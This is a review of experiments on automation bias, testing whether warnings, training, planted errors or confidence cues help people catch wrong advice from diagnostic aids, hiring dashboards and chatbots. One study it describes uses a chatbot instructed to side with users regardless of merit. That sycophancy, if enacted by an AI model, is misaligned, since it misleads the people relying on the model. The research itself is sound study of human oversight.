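The Berlin researchers had participants monitor a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which keeps cabin conditions such as oxygen and pressure within safe limits. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and displayed a diagnosis, such as a blocked valve. Participants could verify the diagnosis by checking tank levels, gas flows and graphs. Each of these was hidden until the participant clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds, so the researchers could measure how much of the necessary evidence each person had opened before accepting a diagnosis.

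Bahner, Hüper and Manzey warned 24 people that a diagnostic aid might fail, and let half of them encounter false diagnoses during training. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports the main result, that people who had experienced false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned. More checking should also mean fewer commission errors, but this is an inference from the finding that people who followed a false diagnosis in the test had tended to check less.

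*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a larger experiment that tested the effect on errors in 88 engineering students. The students spent about four hours learning to use the system and diagnose its faults by hand, then had to pass a test to take part. The researchers warned all of them that the aid was imperfect and that they should always cross-check its diagnoses. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. Everyone then saw either five or twenty correct diagnoses, followed by a final wrong one.

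Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail (20.4%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). The difference is statistically significant, but it is only seven people, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

An early failure had a smaller effect on students' checking than on their errors. Among students who saw twenty correct diagnoses, those who had experienced an early failure opened an average of 97.4% of the necessary evidence, compared with 92.0% for the others. Opening the evidence did not always help. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened everything they needed to reject it. Four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen, three of whom said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. The fifth knew the evidence contradicted the aid but followed the aid anyway, and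 could not clearly explain why.

Those five students checked the evidence but either missed the error or didn't override it. Seeing the aid fail may have made other students read the evidence more attentively as well as open more of it. That would help explain why a small difference in checking came with a large difference in errors, although click records can't confirm it.

### One kind of failure at a time

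The experiment by Bahner and colleagues also showed that this learning can be narrow. They recruited 24 engineering students, excluded one for not following the procedure, and warned everyone to cross-check the aid. For roughly half the students, the aid failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults in training. These students recorded every fault they found and received feedback, so that they would know what the aid had missed. The others trained with an aid that worked perfectly.

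All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes and 14 faults. It raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth faults, and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth. At the first silent failure, 80% of those who had only received the warning missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such failures in training. At the second, the figures were 22% and 18%. These percentages come from only about ten people per group, but the first difference is too large to attribute to chance. The warned group seems to have learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from the special training. However, most of the warned group had to miss a fault first, which could be fatal in a real spacecraft.

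When the aid then gave a false diagnosis, 74% of the students across both groups followed it, and having experienced silent failures made no difference. Students with that experience had looked at the instruments more often when there was no alarm, at about 19 clicks a minute compared with 14, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly. On average, the students opened only 60% of the relevant evidence. In the earlier study with Hüper, by contrast, false diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more carefully but not watch the instruments more closely between alarms.

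Bahner and colleagues consider this a sensible way to trust a machine. An unreliable alarm doesn't mean the diagnoses are unreliable too, and someone who doubted everything would waste a lot of time. They recommend that training include failures of every function. This is feasible for an aid with two functions but much harder for a general AI system, which might invent a reference in one answer and misread a table in the next. An overseer who has learned to look up every reference could still accept the wrong figure from the table.

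The two experiments also produced very different rates of commission error, although students in both had been warned. About three-quarters followed the false diagnosis in Bahner and colleagues' study. In Reichenbach and colleagues' study a fifth did, even among students who had never seen the aid fail. Reichenbach's students had passed a test of manual diagnosis and opened far more of the evidence. The comparison is rough because the faults and procedures differed, but knowing how to diagnose a fault by hand may matter at least as much as knowing that the aid can be wrong.

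### How long the experience lasts

An early failure affected people's checking for longer than it affected their trust. Reichenbach and colleagues asked students to rate their trust in the aid throughout the session. Ratings dropped sharply after the first failure, then slowly recovered as the aid produced correct diagnoses. Checking stayed almost complete until the end, even as trust returned. An employer who surveyed staff about their trust in a system might therefore wrongly conclude that the lesson of a failure had worn off.

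Reichenbach and colleagues found no evidence for their prediction that a longer run of correct diagnoses would make students more careless. Among students who had not seen the aid fail, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, compared with three of 22 after twenty. These numbers are too small to show that longer runs make people more careful.

However, the session lasted only about two hours. An overseer who reviews job applications could see twenty correct outputs in a morning and several thousand before the next serious error. Neither Berlin experiment tested people again days or months later, so their results don't show how often an overseer would need a reminder.

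### Planted errors and rare targets

Airports can supply such reminders continually. Software inserts fake images of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of real bags, and displays a message after each one to show that it was a test. Screeners get regular practice and feedback, and their employer can measure how many of the planted threats they miss.

Laboratory research suggests why this might be useful. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rayed luggage. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only one image in a hundred contained one, they missed 30%. Wolfe's group later found that newly trained airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare. Much of the effect appears to occur because people who almost never find anything become more willing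 to say that nothing is there.

The overseer of an accurate AI system is also looking for rare errors. If rarity alone makes people miss things, some apparent automation bias may have little to do with automation. In Skitka's first experiment, students without the aid had to detect all 100 events, whereas those with it needed to catch only the six that the aid missed. The second group may have missed more because they relied on the aid, because such events were rare for them, or both. Lyell and colleagues point out that making an aid more accurate tends to increase automation bias. Users then encounter fewer errors but are less likely to catch each one.

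Planted errors could offset this with fairly little extra work. Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 outputs, of which five are wrong. Adding 20 planted errors increases the workload by 2% but makes errors almost five times as common, at 25 in 1,020. As with any reliance drill, the organisation could also use the results to estimate over-reliance. The organisation would have to remove each planted error before anyone acted on it.

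Airport screening is only partly comparable to overseeing AI. A screener of this kind usually searches an image for a weapon without a machine's verdict to agree or disagree with, whereas an overseer often sees the system's answer first and has to compare it with evidence that may be incomplete. A planted gun is also indisputably a gun, while people may disagree about whether many hiring decisions are errors. If the results of Bahner and colleagues apply here, overseers will get better at catching the kinds of errors that somebody thought to plant, but little better at catching others.

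More frequent errors might also lead overseers to reject outputs on weaker evidence, so an organisation that plants errors should count wrongly rejected outputs as well as caught errors. Even then, the drill would not fully show how overseers behave with real outputs. Overseers who flag a planted error learn immediately that they were right, but those who override a real output may wait months to find out and may have to defend the decision to a manager in the meantime.

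## Recruiters: a warning that increased checking but not correct choices

Recruiters weigh an applicant's education, experience and personality against a job description, often after an AI system has ranked the candidates. Unlike the students in the flight simulator, they have no infallible gauge to check a recommendation against. Kupfer and colleagues tested whether a written warning helps people in this position, and measured both how much they checked and how well they chose.

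### Three sets of instructions

The researchers asked 93 people to imagine that they worked in human resources (HR). Nine in ten were full-time students, mostly of psychology, and only ten participants had any HR experience. Each participant used a dashboard to pick five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, first head of a marketing department and then branch manager of a psychosocial facility. They had up to ten minutes per job.

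The dashboard's first screen showed a suitability rating for every applicant. Clicking on an applicant opened a profile. The profile led to detail pages on education, abilities and personality, and then to a transcript of the applicant answering a chatbot's personality questions. The researchers planted three errors for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated a third because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only in the profiles and detail pages.

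One group received only a basic description of the dashboard. The second group also read how the AI calculated its ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was therefore essential to check all the relevant information. The third group read that the GDPR made them responsible for the decision and required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons. The second and third groups were both told to check, but only the second was given a reason to think the dashboard might be wrong.

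The warning was about the system's errors and did not mention people's tendency to overlook them. It is closer to point (a) of Article 14(4) of the AI Act, on understanding a system's limitations, than to point (b), on automation bias. A warning like this is also closer to what most software companies would write in a manual.

### More pages opened, similar choices

| Average per person | Basic information | Warning about errors | Notice of responsibility |
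|---|---|---|---|
| First job: detail pages opened | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| First job: correct choices, out of 5 | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Second job: detail pages opened | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Second job: chatbot transcript pages opened | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Second job: correct choices, out of 5 | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Rating of own decisions, out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

For the first job, warned participants opened nearly twice as many detail pages as those given basic information, a statistically significant difference. They also made slightly more correct choices, but this difference was not significant. For the second job, they made slightly fewer correct choices.

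Warned participants did some of their extra checking in the wrong place. For the second job, checking increased significantly only for the chatbot transcripts, which could not reveal any of the planted errors. Warned participants spent 32 seconds on the transcripts, compared with 15 seconds for unwarned participants. A general warning prompts people to check but doesn't show them where to look.

Across all participants, those who opened more detail pages tended to choose better, with a correlation of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. If checking caused the better choices, the extra pages opened for the first job by participants who were warned should have added about 0.25 correct choices on average. The observed gain was 0.29, so the warning may have worked about as well as could be expected. But careful people may both check more and judge better. If so, getting a careless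 person to open more pages would help less.

The experiment did not show that the warning improved choices, but it was too small to rule out an improvement. With about 30 people in each group, the results for the first job are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.1 correct choices to a gain of 0.7. Kupfer and colleagues planned to detect effects of 0.4 standard deviations, but a comparison of two groups this size would find such an effect only about a third of the time. The task was also too easy. Participants with basic information already scored 4.10, compared with an average of 2.5 for choosing at random, so the warning could have added at most 0.9.

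The score doesn't separate over-reliance from under-reliance either. Participants had to pick exactly five applicants, so each unsuitable pick took the place of a suitable applicant. They could have made that mistake by following the dashboard or by wrongly overruling it.

It is hard to say which way the study's other limitations bias its results. Experienced recruiters may trust their own judgement more than students do, but they also have other work waiting. No applicant gained or lost a job, and the psychology students received course credit for taking part. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who earned money for accuracy sought AI advice less and answered more accurately than people who did not. Kupfer's participants may therefore have relied on the dashboard more than people with more at stake would.

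### Better feelings about the same decisions

Warned participants rated their own decisions at 4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72 for those given basic information. The obvious interpretation is that the warning gave them false confidence because they assumed that their extra work had led to better choices.

That may be partly true, but the scale exaggerates it. Two of its four statements were about having invited the most suitable applicants. The other two were "I considered all the information before making a decision" and, scored in reverse, "I accepted the dashboard assessments without checking them." A participant who had opened twice as many pages could truthfully score higher on both. Kupfer and colleagues report only the combined score, so some or all of the difference could come from participants accurately remembering that they had checked. Either way, an employer who evaluated a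 warning by asking staff how well they had decided could be misled, because the ratings would rise even if the appointments did not improve.

The notice of responsibility made people feel more responsible, but they did not check significantly more than the group with basic information. Holding students accountable for accuracy had worked better in flight simulation. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in experiments already expect to be evaluated, so a notice adds little. The content may also have been a problem, since a paragraph about the GDPR gives people no reason to doubt the dashboard.

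### Advice that goes further than the result

According to the paper's abstract, it is important to tell decision makers about possible system errors and to give them less aggregated data, "to reduce automation bias and enhance decision quality". Neither measure significantly increased the number of correct choices. The advice on data comes from a second comparison, in which half the participants saw a single matching score for each applicant and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those with the single score spent less time on the first screen but checked the other pages about as much and chose about as well.

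The abstract's claim depends on how the researchers defined automation bias and decision quality. They treated low checking as automation bias, so a warning that increased checking reduced the bias by definition. They measured decision quality partly by the number of correct choices and partly by people's ratings of their own decisions, and the warning improved those ratings. But more checking and higher self-ratings don't help an applicant whom the dashboard wrongly marked down if the recruiter still rejects them.

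Kupfer and colleagues are more careful in the body of the paper, where they acknowledge that the warned group did not select more suitable applicants and that a warning alone might not be enough. They suggest programming deliberate errors into such systems and pointing them out when users miss them, much as airports do with images of weapons.

### Professional recruiters and better AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua studied 181 professional recruiters hired through a freelancing platform at an average of about $40 an hour. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, judging applicants only on their mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew how good each applicant was at maths. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

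Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters one of three AI systems or none. One system was practically perfect, one was right about 85% of the time, and one about 75%. He told the recruiters how accurate their system was and let them practise with it on eight applications, with feedback. They were much better informed than Kupfer's warned participants, who knew only that errors might occur.

His argument is that a good AI system removes the incentive to make an effort. In his model, the AI gives each applicant a score, s, between 0 and 1. If half of all applicants are suitable, the probability that an applicant with that score is suitable is:

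P = s^(a−1) ÷ [s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1)]

Here a is the AI's precision. The score is useless when a is 1 and becomes more informative as a grows. The recruiter can follow the AI or spend effort C to find out the truth. If a correct decision is worth 1, checking is worthwhile only when the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds C.

A more precise AI can lead to worse decisions. Suppose that C, the effort of checking, is 0.1 and an applicant scores 0.8. With a precision of 2, the applicant has an 80% chance of being suitable. The 20% risk of error is greater than C, so the recruiter checks and decides correctly. With a precision of 3, the chance of being suitable rises to 94%. The 6% risk is less than C, so the recruiter follows the AI without checking and is wrong 6% of the time.

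This model does not depend on automation bias. The recruiter knows exactly how reliable the AI is and sensibly decides not to check, so they would learn nothing new from a warning. An employer who wanted more checking would have to make it easier or make the consequences of mistakes worse for the recruiter.

The recruiters' behaviour broadly fitted the model. Those with the 85% system followed it more often and spent less time on each application than those with the 75% system.

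| | 85% system | 75% system | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | 74% | 53% | – |
| Seconds per application | 19 | 30 | 20 |
| Correct decisions | 74.4% | 75.4% | 72.3% |
| Score weighted by confidence, 1–10 | 7.16 | 7.37 | 7.08 |

The difference in time was highly significant, although the number of clicks on each application did not differ significantly. The paper's best-known claim, that recruiters with the better AI made less accurate assessments, has much weaker support. The two groups' shares of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The claim relies on a score that also rose with recruiters' confidence in their correct decisions, and the difference in that score was only borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls).

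The averages also allow a rough estimate of over-reliance and under-reliance. Of every 100 recommendations from the 85% system, recruiters rejected 26, although only about 15 were wrong. They made 74 correct decisions, which implies that they accepted about half of the wrong recommendations (over-reliance) and rejected about 22% of the right ones (under-reliance). The same calculation for the 75% system gives about 6% over-reliance and 31% under-reliance. The 6% seems implausibly low for such a difficult task, so these estimates may be unreliable. Still, with both systems, recruiters made more mistakes by rejecting right recommendations than by accepting wrong ones.

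Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, would remove the humans from a simple prediction task like this one. The better system would have been right 85% of the time on its own, about ten percentage points more often than the recruiters who used it. Dell'Acqua's model leaves out the possibility that removing recruiters could improve accuracy, because it assumes that a recruiter who makes an effort always finds the truth. In fact, recruiters working without AI were right only 72% of the time. Dell'Acqua says that he made this assumption to keep the mathematics simple and that the basic tension would remain without it.

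Collins is right about this task, but employers may want a recruiter for other reasons. Dell'Acqua mentions that recruiters may know things the AI does not, and that applicants can tailor their CVs to get past screening software. His experiment had a single measurable criterion and gave recruiters little chance to use such knowledge.

Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The descriptions of the two systems differed in wording as well as in numbers (one had performed "very well", the other "well"), so it is unclear which difference recruiters reacted to. He is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort, which are more useful here because they suggest that accurate information about a system can reduce checking as easily as increase it. A provider that truthfully describes its system as 95% accurate may encourage overseers to stop checking its output.

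### Warnings next to a chatbot's answers

Kupfer's participants read their warning once, before they started, but a chatbot can repeat one with every answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested this on 400 crowd workers in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measuring over-reliance and under-reliance separately. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice on the logic questions so that about half of it was wrong.

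One group saw the advice unaltered. A second saw it followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw it with highlights on the words about which the model was uncertain. The fourth saw an argument that implied an answer without stating it. The figures below cover only logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Logic questions | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
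|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 56% | 34% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Answer only implied | 37% | 42% |

The disclaimer was the only intervention that reduced both over-reliance on bad advice and rejection of good advice. Neither reduction was clearly significant by itself, but the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice rose significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62. The other two interventions reduced over-reliance more, but people also appeared to reject more good advice. None of the three significantly improved the final answers.

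This is the best result for a written warning in any of these experiments, but it did not carry over to the jars. When reliance is defined as adopting the chatbot's number almost completely, the disclaimer cut over-reliance from 32% to 21%, while under-reliance rose from 53% to 61%. The rise was not significant, but if it is real, the disclaimer mostly made people more suspicious. That might be acceptable when half of the advice is bad. Out of every 1,000 answers from a system that is wrong 5% of the time, the same changes would lead people to accept five or six fewer wrong answers and reject about 76 more right ones.

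There are other reasons for caution. Bo and colleagues made many comparisons with only two questions of each type, so one good result could be luck. Everyone also had to answer before seeing the advice, which may itself reduce over-reliance. Participants saw the disclaimer only a few times, and Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a fixed message they see every day, as hospital staff do with constant alarms.

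Confidence was again a poor guide to whether people had decided correctly. On the logic questions, across all four groups, confidence rose more when people wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than when they made the right choice. The disclaimer helped in one respect, since people who saw it gained less confidence from following bad advice than from following good advice.

Two experiments published in 2026 were less encouraging. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three deliberately ambiguous cases, each with two plausible diagnoses. After each student chose one, the researchers showed them an argument for the other, which they attributed to ChatGPT. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and in 15.3% without it. Because students rarely switched even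 without the warning, it had little room to reduce switching. And because both diagnoses were plausible, the results can't establish whether switching was a mistake.

The second concerned personal advice. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to side with the user. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less than those who saw none, but they were about as convinced that they had been in the right and no more willing to make amends. The experiment could not rule out a very small benefit, and it had no correct answers to compare against, so it could not measure rates of over-reliance or under-reliance.

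Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them, an explanation that applies well beyond flattery. If so, an overseer could agree with everything in a lesson on automation bias and see no reason to change how they work.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how people deal with false answers from AI systems. They found that general warnings were among the easiest measures to introduce but had the weakest and most mixed effects of those studied. More specific information looked more promising. In one experiment covering three kinds of task, people caught more errors when they had a description of where the system tended to fail. A warning that mentioned missing qualifications and unrecognised titles would have helped Kupfer's participants, who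 might then have skipped the chatbot transcripts.

Kupfer and colleagues' other suggestion was to let people experience failures, but that may not be enough either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a chatbot that had been consistently wrong still persuaded participants 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own answer. The figure fell to 21% only when they were already very confident and had received feedback showing that the chatbot was unhelpful. Recruiters seldom get such feedback, because they rarely find out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

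## Physicians: wrong advice after 20 hours of AI training

Recruiters and crowd workers read their warnings in a minute or two. A course might help more, especially for people who know enough about the subject to spot a wrong answer. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues tested how well physicians in Pakistan handled wrong advice from ChatGPT after 20 hours of AI training.

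### Six patients and three planted errors

The 44 physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had each completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. It covered the capabilities of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and how to prompt them and critically evaluate their output. The trial's abstract and registration don't mention automation bias among the topics, so the physicians may not have learned about their own tendency to trust the model. Even so, 20 hours is probably far more training than most employers will offer under the AI Act's literacy duty.

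Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary medical references. Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. A public record of the trial, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but identifiable by a trained doctor.

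The scoring rewarded reasoning as well as the final answer. According to the registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025), physicians earned points for three plausible diagnoses, the findings for or against each one, their leading diagnosis, and up to three sensible next steps. Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received the planted errors.

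| Average per case | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because both groups received sound advice in at least half of their cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the physicians with flawed advice chose the right leading diagnosis only about 62% of the time in the other three, nearly 29 points below the comparison group. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. The errors could not mislead physicians who never read them, so the drop among those who did may have been around 40 points.

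These are rough estimates, and they are not rates of over-reliance, because the published averages do not distinguish wrong diagnoses made by following the AI from those physicians reached on their own.

### No untrained group

Every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice but not how much the training helped. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, makes the same point and adds that the trial does not show the training to be ineffective. Untrained physicians might have lost more than the 14 points these physicians lost. They might also have lost fewer, because two of the course's three topics covered what the model can do and how to get more out of it, and hours of practice with a tool may make physicians more willing to use it.

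No trial comparing how trained and untrained physicians respond to wrong AI advice has turned up so far, though one may exist. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest substitute found, a teaching exercise with 185 second-year medical students. The students heard a lecture on the capabilities and limitations of AI, ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, and then ranked them again after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than the students whose accuracy stayed the same did, so they could tell that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether the change was for the better. Because every student heard the lecture, the exercise can't show what effect the lecture had.

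A trial to settle the question would train half of the physicians before the test and the rest afterwards, and give some in each half wrong advice. Judging by the precision of Qazi's results, it would need about 240 physicians to have a good chance of detecting that training had halved a 14-point loss. That size may be why nobody seems to have run such a trial, but hospitals are now training many more clinicians than that.

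### Misled, or deprived of good advice

The comparison group in Qazi's trial received correct advice, and no group worked without AI. Part of the 14-point gap may therefore come from correct advice helping the comparison group, rather than from errors harming the other physicians.

That help could be substantial. In an earlier trial by the same team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, trained physicians randomised to use GPT-4o scored 71.4%, and those randomised to work without it scored 42.6%. In the later trial, physicians would have scored about 62% on the cases with planted errors if they matched the comparison group on the rest. Physicians given flawed advice could conceivably have done no worse than they would have alone, since a recommendation with a planted error can still contain useful findings and next steps. The cases may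 have differed in difficulty, though, so comparing the two trials proves little.

Good advice from a model does not always help physicians as much as it did in the earlier Pakistani trial. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians either GPT-4 and conventional resources or conventional resources alone. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, although GPT-4 by itself scored 92%. The abstract of the Pakistani trial calls for more AI education, but the trial measured only the effect of having the model, because physicians in both groups had been trained. The Pakistani physicians also scored far lower without the model than those in Goh's study, which left more room for improvement.

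Studies that include an unaided condition suggest that wrong advice can do harm. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomised 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations significantly reduced their accuracy, whereas correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. The students' confidence did not indicate whether they had been misled. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers, who examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it, so they made more omission errors when they used it.

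So at least some of the 14 points is probably harm. How much is unclear, but it matters to a hospital deciding whether to offer such a tool, because if wrong advice only returns physicians to their unaided level, the tool is worth having even if it often fails.

### Wrong information from any source

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information misleads physicians whatever its source, and that training should not aim for uniform scepticism towards AI.

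Qazi's trial cannot refute their first claim, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. An experiment that Sánchez cites supports the claim. Researchers gave physicians identical wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and it reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. If that holds generally, the physicians in Pakistan may have gone wrong mainly because the advice was plausible, not because it came from a machine. Practice in testing a plausible diagnosis against the patient's findings, whatever its source, would then be more useful than a lesson about trusting machines.

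There is still reason to worry more about AI than about a mistaken colleague, because a widely used model can give the same wrong advice in many hospitals at once rather than misleading one team.

The argument against uniform scepticism seems right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with an LLM, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians switched to the correct answer 64.3% of the time when they had been wrong and the model was right, and kept their correct answer 64.6% of the time when the model was wrong. Doubting everything the model produced would help them keep correct answers, but they would also accept fewer of the model's corrections. If they rejected all of its answers, their accuracy would return to 70.8%.

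Physicians need a way to tell which AI recommendations to doubt. A general course can only partly provide this, because it ends before the physician sees the case.

### A traffic light for each recommendation

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested giving physicians that information at the moment of decision. The study randomised 72 physicians, all with AI training, into two groups that diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time the advice to both groups contained planted errors in three of the six cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard medical benchmark, and a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

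The rating came from three LLMs made by different companies. Lahore University of Management Sciences' registered plan names them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the three was rating its own family's advice. Each gave its confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the three figures:

- **Red** if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy.
- **Orange** if it was above the benchmark but below 100%.
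- **Green** only if it was 100%, and even then the usual AI safety warning stayed on the screen.

Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 90%. Ratings of 95%, 92% and 80% average 89%, so the light is red. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 97% give orange. One model's rating slightly below 100% is enough to prevent a green light, so physicians using this rule might rarely see green.

Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true gain could be trivial or large, but the cues are one of the few interventions that improved people's final decisions. The warning to Kupfer's recruiters and the chatbot disclaimer did not.

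However, the trial tests more than awareness. A warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes applies equally to all six cases, but a red-light rating on the fourth case gives information about that case, which even a physician who had never heard of automation bias could use. The rating can therefore improve physicians' judgement, whereas a general warning may only make them more suspicious. The benchmark figure is closer to a general warning, but physicians saw it together with the rating, so the trial can't separate their effects. That would have required two more groups, one shown only the benchmark figure and one shown only the rating.

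The trial may also overstate how well the light works. The researchers planted the errors, so the three rating models were not especially likely to make the same ones. In ordinary use, the errors come from the model itself. Models trained on much the same text may well make the same mistake, in which case all three would give a wrong diagnosis high confidence and the light would be orange or green. A physician who had learned to rely on the colours would then be worse off than one with no light.

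A cue attached to an individual answer, such as a citation, can mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's correct answer in 34% of cases without a supporting citation and 77% with one. But physicians who had been right resisted a wrong answer in 92% of cases without a citation and only 35% with one. Answers with citations may differ from the others in other ways, so the citation may not account for the whole change. Still, physicians appear to have treated citations as much stronger evidence of correctness than they were.

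Half of the recommendations in the traffic-light trial were wrong, far more than in normal practice. Suppose the cues raised scores by 17 points when the recommendation was wrong and lowered them by 2 points when it was right, because some physicians rejected good advice. The average gain would be 7.5 points, about what the trial found. If only 5% of recommendations were wrong, the same cues would lower the average score by about one point. The abstract doesn't report results separately for wrong and right recommendations, so it is unclear whether the cues lowered scores when the recommendation was right.

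Physicians also had about twelve minutes per case, with no patients waiting. The registered plan lists time pressure, financial incentives that favour speed, and fatigue as reasons clinicians accept AI recommendations uncritically. A light takes a second to read, so clinicians under these pressures might be more likely to keep using it than to keep checking carefully, but someone still has to spend the extra minutes on the cases it marks red.

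### How far experience protects

Medical experience might protect physicians from automation bias even if a course in AI does not. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, which the researchers had chosen but presented as the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

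| Mammograms rated correctly | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the others but still misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with one. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was, an error that could send a healthy woman for further tests.

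These figures don't estimate rates in routine screening, which could be higher or lower. No patient's care depended on the readings, and radiologists might take more care with a real patient. But nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than from systems in clinical use, so radiologists in routine screening would have less reason to become suspicious. Like Qazi's trial, the experiment compares wrong advice with right advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without AI.

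In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. The numbers were 18 and 14 for moderately experienced readers, and 19 and 19 for very experienced readers. Experience appears to have protected the last group completely, but with so few readers the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

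Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports more encouraging results for practising doctors from another set of experiments. Their accuracy held steady when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale, and those with more clinical experience were more resistant to it. Medical students deferred to the wrong advice noticeably more. One of the researchers suggests in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert uses the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

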